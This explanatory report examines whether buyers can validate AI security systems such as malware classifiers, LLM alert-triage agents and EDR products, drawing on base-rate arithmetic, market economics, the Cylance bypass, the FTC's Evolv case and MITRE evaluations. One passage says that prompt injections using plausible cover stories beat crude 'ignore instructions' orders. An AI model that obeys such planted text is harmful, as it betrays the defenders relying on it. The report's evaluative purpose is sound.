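# Whether trust in AI security systems can rest on validation rather than vendor assurances

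## What an AI security system is and what trusting one requires

An AI security system is a product that uses machine learning to detect, judge or act on threats to computers and the data on them. Companies run such systems on laptops, mail servers, networks and cloud accounts, and increasingly around other AI models. Older security software followed rules that engineers wrote by hand, so an expert could work out in advance what the program would do with a given file or log-in. An expert can't do this with a system that learned its rules from examples, and attackers benefit from its mistakes. An organisation that installs one therefore needs a reason to trust it, and the easiest one to find is the vendor's assurance. Security practitioners and researchers disagree about whether that is enough, and about what should replace it if it isn't.

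### Kinds of system and what they may do

A malware classifier reads a program file and returns a score for how likely the file is to be malicious. If the score is above a threshold, the computer blocks the file or sends it to a sandbox, an isolated machine where it can do no harm. An anomaly detector learns, without examples of attacks, what is usual for each person, device or service and flags departures, such as a log-in to a machine the user has never used. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software on each computer that records activity, raises alarms and can block an attack. EDR products often contain both kinds of detector.

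All of this produces more alarms than people can read. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) ran anomaly detectors over real log-in records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, and the signals for novel behaviour fired 32,000 times a day. That volume explains the appeal of a newer product, an agent built on a large language model (the technology behind chatbots). The agent reads each alert, searches the logs for context, then closes the alert or passes it to a human analyst in the company's security operations centre.

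Guardrails are filters or rules that protect AI models themselves by limiting what they may receive, output or do. Related tools called detectors vet "skills", the packages of instructions and code that users add to AI agents. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) collected one detector's reports on about 85,000 skills from a public hub. The detector advised against installing 45.8% of them, but we cannot tell from the reports alone whether the hub is very dangerous or the detector flags far too many safe skills.

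The authority that companies give these systems varies widely. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a prototype agent that can only read data and log its decisions. According to *AgentSOC* (2026), analysts in many operations centres still carry out the final response. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a system that may take reversible steps once a second AI agent has checked them, but must wait for a human before making any irreversible change to the network. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) reports that Blackpoint Cyber, a security company, launched a product in July 2026 that acts on its own to contain high-confidence attacks on Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts.

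*Evaluating autonomous self-healing against persistent cyber-attacks* (Gijsen, Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues, 2026) reports that security teams gradually accepted AI for monitoring but hesitated over automatic countermeasures, which might interrupt the services they were supposed to protect. In Canale's simulation of a company with 200 staff, automatic containment stopped 17 attacks in a median of 8.9 minutes, while humans who reviewed every alert stopped 32 in a median of 28.7 minutes. Two of the 16 actions the automatic system took each day affected harmless activity.

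### The alert agent

This report's example is an agent of this kind, called the alert agent, which judges 10,000 security events a day at an imaginary company. About ten of them are real attacks, so the base rate, the share of events that are real attacks, is 0.1%. The agent can close an event as harmless, pass it to an analyst, or cut the computer involved off the network. Its workload is light by real standards. *AgentSOC* cites surveys in which large companies receive more than 100,000 alerts a day and leave nearly 70% of them uninvestigated.

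The agent's miss rate is the share of real attacks that it fails to flag. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that it wrongly flags. Attacks are so rare that even a low false-positive rate produces more false alarms than true ones. A false alarm takes some of an analyst's time or, if the agent acts on it, leaves an employee unable to use a computer. A miss can do much more harm, because nobody may ever look at a closed alert again, as Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*.

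Their experiment closely resembles the alert agent's job. They replayed four days of recorded network activity, took 1,247 alerts from it, 225 of them related to an attack, and gave every alert to five common designs of AI agent. Each design could search the surrounding logs before it closed or escalated the alert. The best of the five missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%. Tsegai and colleagues then built a sixth design, in which one agent proposes a verdict, another argues against it and a third decides. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to humans. All six designs ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from April 2025, which is far behind the models of late 2026, so the absolute figures are out of date. The gap between designs matters more, because it means a buyer learns little from the name of the model inside a product. The 3.1% also needs some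 caution, because the researchers created the sixth design after studying how the others failed on those same alerts.

### Why the behaviour is hard to predict

AI security systems are hard to trust partly because they learn rules that nobody wrote. In Canale's tests on 184,103 Windows programs, MalConv, a malware classifier that reads the raw bytes of a file, caught 99.92% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Canale then kept one group of harmless programs, all built with the same Microsoft programming tools, out of the training data. Tested on that group, MalConv gave so many harmless files top scores that any threshold strict enough to hold false positives to 1% caught no malware. It had learned to treat the tools used to build a file as a sign of whether the file was malicious. A second classifier, which used structural features of the file, still caught 99.2%, a difference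 that could not be seen from MalConv's original score.

Language-model agents pick up similar habits. In the experiment by Tsegai and colleagues, one agent design closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. Its designers had not told it that an empty search means the event was harmless, and the agent may have searched in the wrong place.

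An AI security system can also give different outputs for the same input. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes running each of 26 prompts ten times through systems that check AI-written code for security flaws. On average, about 81% of a prompt's runs gave its most common verdict, and only about eight of the 26 prompts got the same verdict all ten times. Some models are more consistent. When Canale repeated a run with deliberate randomness switched off, a small Gemini model gave identical verdicts on all 169 alerts, though the larger Gemini 4 did not reliably repeat its verdicts under the same setting. If a system's verdicts vary, passing a test once does not show that it would pass the same test again.

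Conditions change after a classifier is trained, as staff install new software, departments reorganise, and attackers write new malware. Canale trained a classifier on three months of data and tracked its performance over the next eleven. Its threshold should have kept the false positive rate to 0.1%, but the rate reached 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. The usual summary measure of accuracy hardly changed in that time, so a team monitoring only that measure would have missed the increase.

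A vendor can also replace the model inside a product without changing the product's name or screens. Yang and colleagues measured the effect of such a swap using F1, a score between 0 and 1 that falls when a detector misses attacks or raises false alarms. On one set of real skills, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard scored 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4 and 0.79 with Qwen3.6. More training carries a similar risk. Canale gave a small alert-judging model a further round of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The model had wrongly closed 36% of alerts from attack types missing from its training before that round, and it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% afterwards across six runs.

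All of this would hold if nobody attacked the system, but an attacker writes part of what the alert agent reads: file names, command text and the reasons given for unusual requests. This allows prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material that an AI model reads are meant to make it act against its user. In Canale's tests, crude orders to ignore earlier instructions rarely worked. Plausible cover stories worked better, such as a note that an engineering team had authorised a debugging tool for an urgent repair. An adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and changes method in response, can keep trying stories until one succeeds, so average performance on ordinary events does not set an upper limit on the damage.

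An analyst also cannot easily tell a sound verdict from a weak one by its tone. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, observes that human colleagues hedge, escalate and admit ignorance, whereas AI systems write almost as fluently without good grounds as with them. Canale's fine-tuned models produced a confidence score of 0.9 for every answer because every training example had that score.

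### Three claims a buyer must judge

The claim that the alert agent works combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that it performs well on ordinary traffic, with acceptable miss and false-positive rates on events like the company's own. The second is that it resists attack, so those rates hold when somebody shapes events to defeat it. The third is that it stays within its authority, so it isolates only the computers it is allowed to isolate and closes only the alerts it is allowed to close.

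Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. An agent that never touched a forbidden server could still miss nine attacks in ten. Good results on last month's logs are weak evidence that an agent will catch an intruder who has bought the same product and practised on it. An agent's authority depends as much on the company's choices as on the agent's abilities. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework from inside a large enterprise, rates what an agent can do on one scale and what it is allowed to do on another. The first rating informs the second but does not determine it.

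Security chiefs seem to worry most about an AI agent's authority to act. *SENTINEL-RL* lists five concerns they raise before approving an autonomous agent: the consequences of false positives, whether staff can undo an action, whether they can test a containment step before it runs, whether the system satisfies auditors, and when a human must step in. Only the first is about accuracy. Authority also covers less dramatic actions such as closing an alert, which causes no disruption but can end the company's only chance to catch an intruder.

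### Trust, trustworthiness and calibration

Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on how people use machines, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or automatic, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to harm. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow, though an operator can trust a machine and still not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on. Trustworthiness is the degree to which the system does what its user needs, regardless of what anyone believes about it.

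Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call too much trust "overtrust" and too little "distrust", and give examples of harm from both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits. Trust also needs to be calibrated for each function. If the alert agent is excellent on stolen passwords and poor on theft by employees, a single level of trust in the agent will be wrong for at least one.

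Daily experience is a poor basis for setting that level, because analysts see every false alarm the agent sends them but not the attacks it wrongly closed. Banstola, Irving and Al Faisal (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, spent more than a year in a security operations centre, where they built an AI companion for the analysts. The more the analysts shaped its behaviour, the more comfortable they became trusting its output. Some of that comfort may have been justified, since people who adapt a tool to their work often improve it, but it doesn't measure the miss rate.

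*Trust-Based Security; Or, Trust Considered Harmful* (Singer and Bishop, 2020) objects to building trust at all. Under its definition, Anna trusts Bill if she relies on him to meet her expectations and cannot, or chooses not to, monitor or control how he does so. Every such relationship gives an attacker a way in. A security team should therefore list what it relies on, then add controls and monitoring until the trust that remains is small enough to accept. For the alert agent, the team might block it from isolating certain servers and have a person review a sample of closed alerts.

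This advice is sound for authority, where a control can often replace trust entirely, but it helps less with judgement. The company bought the agent because nobody can read 10,000 events a day, and a staff large enough to check every verdict would make the agent pointless. Singer and Bishop themselves grant that checking never eliminates reliance. It spreads reliance over the component, the tools that check it and the people who run those tools, and usually nobody checks those tools or people.

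### Validation, verification and certification

Formal validation is a documented procedure for checking whether a system does what its user needs. The criteria are set beforehand, and someone other than the seller does the checking. For example, the company with the alert agent might write down that the agent must catch at least 19 in 20 attacks of certain kinds and raise at most 50 false alarms a day, then have an outside team test it by replaying the company's logs with attacks added. "Formal" here describes the procedure and doesn't imply mathematics.

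Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system, or part of one, satisfies a precisely stated property. Engineers could hope to prove that the agent's command to isolate a computer never reaches a machine on a protected list, but they could not prove that the agent flags every attack, because nobody has a precise definition of an attack. Verification can therefore be part of validation, but a verified system may still be useless to its buyer.

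In certification, a recognised body declares that a product has met a published standard. The best-known scheme for security products is the Common Criteria. Dykstra explains that such schemes give purchasers structured evidence from a third party because no purchaser can fully understand a complex product alone. A certificate covers only the standard's requirements, which may differ from the buyer's, and only the version that the evaluators examined. If a product's model changes every few weeks, the version in use will soon differ from the one they examined.

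### The positions in dispute

In Computer Weekly's *Confidence in AI-powered cyber must be earned, not assumed* (2026), Haris Pylarinos argues that security leaders should want evidence-based confidence instead of trust, which, in Pylarinos's usage, implies belief without verification. That confidence is close to what Lee and See call calibrated trust, so the disagreement is partly about terminology. Pylarinos also warns that guardrails don't prove resilience, since a model that behaves well in a demonstration may fail on new inputs. Pylarinos founded and runs Hack The Box, a security training and testing company that stands to gain if buyers demand more tests. The article gives no figures for its claim that testers often get past basic safeguards quickly, but the warning about demonstrations doesn't depend on that claim, and Canale's results with MalConv support the warning.

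People who agree that trust requires evidence can still disagree about which evidence to accept. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners about AI in software engineering and found that organisations established trust through operation, engineering, statistics or containment. Views on AI security systems divide in similar ways.

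Defenders of vendor assurance hold that the seller knows the product best and has a reputation and contracts to lose. Supporters of independent adversarial testing want people or programs with no stake in the sale to try to make the system fail. Supporters of audits think outsiders must also see the company's non-public records, systems and practices. Supporters of explanation want the system, or a separate method, to explain each verdict in a way an analyst can check. Others rely on mathematical proof and on limits that hold whatever the model outputs. The most sceptical buyers trust only a record of how the system has performed on their own network against real intruders.

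## The case for relying on the vendor

The best argument for taking the vendor's word is that the vendor may have thousands of networks to learn from, while the company running the alert agent has only one. Suppose a new attack technique reaches the average customer once in ten years. A company on its own might encounter it once in the product's lifetime and fail to notice. A vendor with 5,000 customers would encounter it more than once a day and could retrain the agent before the technique reached most of them.

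The vendor also knows things about the agent that outsiders can't easily find out, such as what was in its training data and which kinds of alert it got wrong before release. It can also afford to test the agent properly. Measuring a miss rate well takes hundreds of staged attacks, people with the skill to stage them, and a copy of a real network where the attacks can do no damage. A vendor pays for this once and spreads the cost over all its customers, most of whom could not afford it alone. Customers who ran their own tests would have to pay again whenever the vendor replaced the model, and only the vendor can test every release before it ships.

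Vendors have some reason to do this work well. They sell by subscription, so an unhappy customer can leave at renewal, and security chiefs talk to one another. Customers can also hand over control gradually. Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act* (2026), a sponsored article by Aqsa Taylor of the vendor Exaforce, describes customers who begin with the AI as an assistant that gathers evidence and recommends actions for an analyst to approve or reject. These customers let the AI act alone only after it has built up a good record on a given kind of alert, and only within limits they set.

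So the vendor is the best-informed witness a buyer could call. Unfortunately it also has the most to lose by describing the product's mistakes.

### Buyers who cannot judge quality

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Akerlof wrote about used cars, but the same reasoning applies to alert agents. Suppose half the agents on sale are worth $300,000 a year to a buyer, half are worth $100,000, and buyers can't tell them apart. A sensible buyer offers no more than the average, $200,000. If a good agent costs $250,000 a year to build and run, its vendor would lose money at $200,000, so it leaves the market. Buyers work out that only poor agents remain and cut their offers to $100,000, even though no vendor has lied.

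Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, applied the argument to security in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). Bruce Schneier, who writes on security for general readers, took it up in *A Security Market for Lemons* (2007). His example was the Secustick, a USB memory stick meant to erase itself after too many wrong passwords. Its maker said French intelligence had approved it. The Dutch website Tweakers broke its protection completely, but to a shopper it would have looked much like a secure memory stick, since both would have come with an impressive list of features.

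One reply is that companies buy security products repeatedly, so bad vendors should lose their reputations. That works for false alarms, which customers notice, but much less well for attacks whose alerts the agent wrongly closed. Even if such an attack surfaces months later, several other products will also have failed to stop it, so the blame is shared. A vendor that worries about renewals therefore has a stronger reason to reduce false alarms than missed attacks. The easiest way to reduce false alarms is to make the agent flag less activity, which causes it to miss more attacks.

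### What would make an assurance credible

Akerlof thought that guarantees and brand names could keep such a market working. A guarantee helps because it costs the seller of a bad product more than the seller of a good one. Suppose a vendor promises $1 million to any customer who suffers a breach the agent should have stopped. If one customer in a hundred does each year, the promise costs the vendor $10,000 per customer each year. If one in ten does, it costs $100,000, and the vendor has to raise its price or withdraw the offer. A buyer could therefore learn something about the product from the offer, without testing it.

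Actual warranties are more modest. In 2016 SentinelOne, which sells EDR software, announced that it would pay up to $1,000 per computer, and at most $1 million per company, if its product failed to stop ransomware, which is malware that locks up a victim's files and demands payment. A serious breach at a large company can cost many times that. Such warranties also usually carry conditions, such as requiring the customer to have certain settings switched on. Each condition gives the vendor another reason to refuse a claim and makes the same offer cheaper for a weak competitor to copy. A buyer would do well to ask how many claims the vendor has paid.

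A vendor can also disclose how it tests. *Gold Rush Or Fool's Gold?*, by Forrester, which advises companies on technology purchases, lists the usual methods. Some vendors rely on customers' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, which for the alert agent would mostly record whether analysts liked its write-ups. Some block wrong answers with guardrails, and some compare outputs with a "golden" dataset of agreed answers. Others have people check a sample, or ask a second language model to judge the first, a method Forrester calls inherently unreliable.

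Forrester most trusts vendors whose own experts review every output, and holds that this is the only method that guarantees accuracy at scale, provided the experts are right. But an expert who reviews a closed alert starts from the evidence the agent gathered, and if the agent searched the wrong logs, the expert may never open the right ones. Checking only a sample is unlikely to catch misses because they are so rare. If the alert agent closes about 9,900 events a day and misses one attack every ten days, a reviewer who reads 100 closed events a day would need, on average, nearly three years to find a single miss.

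The most useful thing a vendor can offer is probably a trial on the buyer's own data. The company could run the agent for a month alongside its current defenses, with no power to act. The agent would judge 300,000 events, nearly all of them harmless, and the company would have a good estimate of the false-positive rate within days. It would learn much less about misses, because a trial reveals only the missed attacks that somebody else caught. The company could plant some attacks itself, but it would then be paying for the kind of test that the vendor's assurance was supposed to make unnecessary.

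### How far liability bites

In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, one of the largest EDR vendors, crashed Windows computers around the world and grounded thousands of flights. It's hard to think of a clearer case of a security product harming its buyers, so the lawsuits that followed are a fair test of what vendors stand to lose in court.

Software contracts normally cap the vendor's liability, often at roughly a year's fees. Delta Air Lines put its losses from the outage at around $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract limited the company's liability to single-digit millions, which would be at most about 2% of Delta's figure. Delta sued in October 2024. A customer who proves gross negligence can sometimes recover more than the cap, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed Delta to pursue that claim.

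Passengers, who had no contract with CrowdStrike, did worse. CrowdStrike (2025) announced that a federal court in Texas had dismissed their class action because a federal law on airline deregulation overrides state-law claims related to airline services. The court held that the law applied even though the passengers had sued a software company, not an airline. Since the ruling rested on aviation law, it does not settle how much care a security vendor owes to people with whom it has no contract.

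Insurance doesn't reliably cover losses above a vendor's liability cap. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that an insurer told an Illinois federal court it owed United Airlines nothing for the CrowdStrike outage, arguing that third parties had already compensated the airline in full. That is only the insurer's position, but a buyer that relies on its policy to cover such losses may also have to dispute the claim with its insurer.

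An outage is easier to sue over than a missed attack. In the outage, everyone knew within hours which product had failed. A customer who sued over a missed attack would have to show that the agent should have caught it, that the miss caused the damage, and that its own staff had set the product up correctly. A vendor therefore has far more reason to fear liability for a bad update than for a poor miss rate.

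### The figure missing from the headline

Suppose the vendor's word is entirely true, and the alert agent really does detect 99% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 1%. Each day it judges 10 attacks and 9,990 harmless events. It flags 9.9 of the attacks on average (99% of 10) and 99.9 of the harmless events (1% of 9,990). That makes about 110 alarms a day, of which about 9% are real:

9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 99.9) ≈ 0.09

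Most people expect a much higher number because they read "99% detection" as "99% of alarms are real". Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and Its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) showed that when attacks are rare, the share of alarms that are real depends mainly on the false-positive rate. The table keeps detection at 99% and changes only the false-positive rate.

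| False-positive rate | Real attacks flagged per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 | 99.9 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 10.0 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 9.9 | 1.0 | 91% |

By contrast, with a 1% false-positive rate, lowering detection from 99% to 90% reduces the share of alarms that are real only from 9% to about 8%. However, misses increase from one every ten days to one every day.

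If an analyst needs 15 minutes to clear a false alarm, 100 false alarms take 25 hours, or about a full working day for three people. If the company lets the agent isolate computers without approval, about 100 harmless events a day could each cut an employee off from the network.

A headline that gives only the detection rate therefore omits the figure the buyer most needs, the share of alarms that will be real on the buyer's own network. Calculating that share also requires the false-positive rate and the base rate. A headline accuracy figure is no better. Because only 10 events in 10,000 are attacks, a program that closed every event unread would be 99.9% accurate, while the agent described above is 99% accurate.

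A vendor can also produce a flattering number honestly, through its choice of test data. If it tests the agent on 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless events, the agent will flag 990 attacks and 10 harmless events, so 99% of its alarms will be real. At the company, 9% of the same product's alarms are real. Even careful research can use data with a different share of attacks. In the replay by Tsegai and colleagues, 18% of the alerts were related to an attack, compared with 0.1% of the alert agent's events, so the mix of true and false alarms in one does not predict the mix in the other.

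Many headline figures aren't error rates. Taylor's article for Help Net Security reports that one Exaforce customer, Invisible Technologies, cut its average time to investigate an alert by 95% and saved the equivalent of more than six full-time staff each month. Those savings may well be real, and they would help a small team. But they don't show whether alerts were judged correctly, since a program that closed every alert instantly would save even more time. Vendors also advertise 100% detection in exercises run by MITRE, a US non-profit, but buyers still have to find out about false alarms themselves.

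Before comparing products, a buyer needs each detector's detection rate and false-positive rate from the same test, at the same setting. The owner of almost any detector can make it more sensitive to catch more, or less sensitive to get fewer false positives. If a vendor quotes the two rates from different settings, the buyer can't get both at once.

### Cylance's antivirus

Cylance, which BlackBerry bought in 2019, sold CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used machine learning to detect malicious programs. *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (Loeb, 2019) quotes the company's marketing claim that AI could predict attacks "weeks, months, or even years ahead of a campaign".

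In July 2019 Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a small Australian security firm, announced that they could make Cylance's product accept known malware as harmless. According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, their method worked on all ten of the most prominent malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger set of 384. They spent about a week on the analysis, the method and the blog post. They had picked Cylance because it was well known, relied almost purely on AI and was easy to download. They had also tried to get CrowdStrike's product, but it was harder to obtain.

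BlackBerry (2019) replied three days after the announcement. It denied that the bypass was universal and said the technique defeated one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. It had added controls against tampering, changed the model so that no group of features could dominate a verdict, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The company sent out these changes automatically, so customers did not have to do anything. This is the strongest case for relying on the vendor, because BlackBerry repaired the model within three days and no buyer could have repaired it at all.

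The CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes warnings about software flaws, was less reassuring in its later notice, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). The notice gave the bypass's reported success rate as about 85% of malicious files, compared with 50% in Cylance's own tests. The center concluded that an attacker would need little effort at either rate. It expected the update to stop this specific trick but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" allowed others, and it advised customers to keep other kinds of protection in place. In a statement included in the same notice, Cylance described the flaw as "fully remediated".

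BlackBerry then asked SE Labs, an independent testing company, to test the repaired product. SE Labs altered common, damaging malware using the researchers' techniques and some others. BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that the product blocked every variation. This is better evidence than the company's word alone, and it answers part of CERT's doubt. But the announcement gives neither the number of files nor the false-positive rate, and a product that has just been changed to flag files more readily is likely to block more harmless programs too.

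Ashkenazy and Zini published without warning the company first, which Loeb called completely irresponsible. They replied that they had found a weakness in an approach rather than a bug in a program. Whoever was right about disclosure, customers learned of the weakness from two outsiders who had a week to spend on it. The vendor had the model, the training data and good reason to look, but had either not found the problem or not told anyone.

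### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technologies sells AI scanners that look for weapons on people walking into schools, stadiums and hospitals. Its customers are in much the same position as buyers of AI network security. Real threats are rare, and an ordinary customer can't measure the miss rate.

Evolv's chief executive, Peter George, said the company had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives", according to BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*. Evolv could also point to a 2021 test of its scanners at an Ohio stadium by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi. NCS4's report, published in 2022, gave the scanners 2.84 out of 3. Evolv described this as validation by a "fully independent third party".

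There was also a private version of the report, which NBC Chicago says ran to 52 pages, compared with 25 for the public one. IPVM, a security equipment research firm that Evolv had not allowed to test its scanners, obtained the private version through a public records request and shared it with BBC News. The private version rated the detection of large knives 1.3 out of 3 and showed that the scanner had missed them in 42% of 24 walkthroughs. With so few walkthroughs, the true miss rate could easily be 25% or 60%, but it cannot be anywhere near zero.

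IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* says the product scored 2.84 despite that result because the score averaged many criteria, including working LED lights and an icon for the network connection, and that Evolv had drafted the criteria itself. IPVM's documents include a draft agreement that names Evolv as the test's sponsor. Two people familiar with the costs estimated the payment at about $20,000, and Evolv separately sponsored at least two luncheons listed at $10,000 each. The report went through at least 14 drafts. In one, an Evolv employee deleted the conclusion that "knives were not consistently detected".

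NCS4 and Evolv both dispute the significance of the edits. NCS4 told IPVM that it kept control of the original, used tracked changes only to collect comments, and did not change any evaluator's rating. Evolv said it had never asked for changes to scores, but IPVM found an email in which Evolv's marketing chief asked NCS4 to delete a score, which NCS4 kept. Evolv also argued that publishing a scanner's weaknesses would give attackers a blueprint, and that prospective customers could read the private report if they signed a confidentiality agreement. This is a reasonable argument for withholding details from the public, but it doesn't justify calling the result a success in the public version or continuing to say "all".

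Evolv had been advertising the NCS4 report as a validation of capabilities. The most damaging reply came from NCS4 itself, which said its reports were observations and not "a validation of capabilities".

### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law against deceptive business practices. In November 2024 it brought a case against Evolv, alleging that the company had falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. According to the complaint, a scanner at a school failed to detect a seven-inch knife in October 2022, and an attacker then used the knife to stab a student. Officials responded by raising the sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate reached 50%. If that means the scanners flagged half of the people carrying nothing dangerous, a school with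 1,000 pupils would stop about 500 of them every morning.

*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) describes the complaint's further allegation about the test report, that Evolv called NCS4 fully independent without disclosing that Evolv had helped design the test, worked with NCS4 to remove negative findings, and paid for luncheons at NCS4's conferences. Evolv settled, so no court ruled on whether the allegations were true.

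The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, put the settlement into effect that December. It bars Evolv, whose scanners were supposed to find every knife, from misrepresenting their accuracy, false alarms or test results. It also let certain schools cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023, but it gave no refunds, even to schools that cancelled. Ferguson explains that the Supreme Court had ruled in 2021 that the provision the Commission used allows only orders about future conduct.

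Hunterbrook Media's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* reports that many schools stayed with Evolv after the FTC settlement, though the publisher's affiliated fund held Evolv shares at the time. Investors may do better than the schools. Ruscoe (2026), in *AI Security Co. Investors Seek 1st OK For $15M Settlement*, reports a proposed payment to shareholders who said Evolv had overstated its scanners' effectiveness and wrongly counted revenue from unpaid trials.

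The Commission has pursued other AI claims. Shortly before the Evolv case, it announced Operation AI Comply, a set of five actions over deceptive claims about AI or deceptive uses of it. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, which makes facial-recognition software, of claiming one of the highest accuracy rates on the market without evidence. In 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general text.

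These cases make it riskier for vendors to invent numbers. But they come after the sale, sometimes years after, and they work best against claims that are plainly false or unsupported. It is much harder to make a case against a vendor that truthfully advertises 99% detection but leaves the buyer to discover that nine in ten alarms are false.

The Commission has since turned to the companies whose models many newer security products use. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported at the end of September that the agency was investigating the two AI developers and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. In mid-October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each company received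 a 50-page demand covering security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). On October 26 the Commission also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic, which was pitching its shares to investors that day, has said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

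## The case for independent adversarial testing

Regulators can punish a vendor for a false claim, but usually only after customers have relied on it. Supporters of adversarial testing want someone to try to make the product fail before the company buys it, and they argue that nothing else can show whether a defence works. A payroll program that has paid a thousand employees correctly will probably pay the next one correctly, because nobody is looking for cases it gets wrong. The alert agent's long run of correct verdicts on ordinary events is weak evidence of how it will handle an attack, because attackers search for cases it gets wrong and can create them.

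Testing can also reveal differences between products that look alike to a buyer. SecureIQLab (2026), a testing laboratory, ran more than 4,500 attacks against 12 firewalls, which control the traffic into and out of a network, on identical cloud machines. The firewalls' security scores ranged from 36.3% to 98.5%. Testing sometimes leads vendors to fix their products, too. According to NSS Labs' *Cyber Assessment Firm Identifies Evasion Vulnerabilities in Enterprise Firewall Products*, Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet issued updates after the laboratory found ways to get attacks past their firewalls.

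### How MITRE tests endpoint products

The best-known public test of EDR products comes from MITRE, a non-profit whose exercises vendors often quote. Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* describes how its staff prepare one. Analysts first use public intelligence reports and malware samples to choose a real group of attackers and write a scenario that follows the group's habits. A second team builds the attack tools and an imitation of a victim's network, then carries out the whole intrusion. A third team works out what traces each action leaves, so that MITRE knows what a product could have detected.

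Vendors volunteer their products and install them on the network beforehand. In the detection test, the products may not interfere with the attack. MITRE runs it to the end and records what each product reported about every small action, or substep. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024) describe the grades in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*. The lowest grade means that the product has no record of the action. The next, "telemetry", means that the product recorded the action but did not flag it as malicious. The three higher grades require a flag and differ in whether the product also identified the attacker's purpose and method. MITRE notes separately whether a detection came late or appeared only after the vendor changed the product's settings.

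In the protection test, products may block the attack, and MITRE records the step at which each one does. One 2022 scenario began with an emailed Word document. Code hidden in the document downloaded a malicious program, which contacted the attacker's server, changed the computer's settings to survive a restart, and fetched a second program to search Outlook for passwords. Of 22 products, 21 blocked the attack at some point, most of them as soon as the user opened the document.

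MITRE publishes all the results and doesn't rank the products. This makes sense because a company with no cloud accounts has little use for a ranking that depends on cloud attacks. But buyers then have to interpret hundreds of grades for each product. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that many practitioners struggle to do so, and vendors readily interpret the grades for them.

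### Several scores of 100%

After the round that imitated the criminal groups Carbanak and FIN7, CrowdStrike said it had detected 100% of the attack's 20 steps. Shen and colleagues compared this with MITRE's data, which divide the 20 steps into 174 substeps. The product did not record 22 of them, and it raised no alarm for 88 of the 152 it did record.

| What is counted | CrowdStrike's result | Share |
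|---|---|---|
| Steps detected, by the company's count | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| Substeps recorded | 152 of 174 | 87% |
| Substeps that raised an alarm | 64 of 174 | 37% |

The lowest figure isn't necessarily the fairest, because many substeps look like routine administration, and a product that raised an alarm at every one would bury analysts in false alarms. A defender mainly needs one clear alarm early enough to act on, but a buyer can't tell from either the 100% or the 37% figure how early that alarm came.

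The 2025 round produced another set of perfect scores. Sophos announced that it had detected all 16 steps and 90 substeps. SecuritySenses' *CrowdStrike Leads the Way in the 2025 MITRE ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* repeats CrowdStrike's claim of 100% detection, 100% protection and no false positives. Forrester's account shows how much two such results can differ. CrowdStrike's product grouped related alerts into cases, so it produced only a handful of detections in each scenario, while Sophos's produced hundreds of alerts, though its console may hide some of the less serious ones. Sophos's product also blocked harmless activity in a test of false positives.

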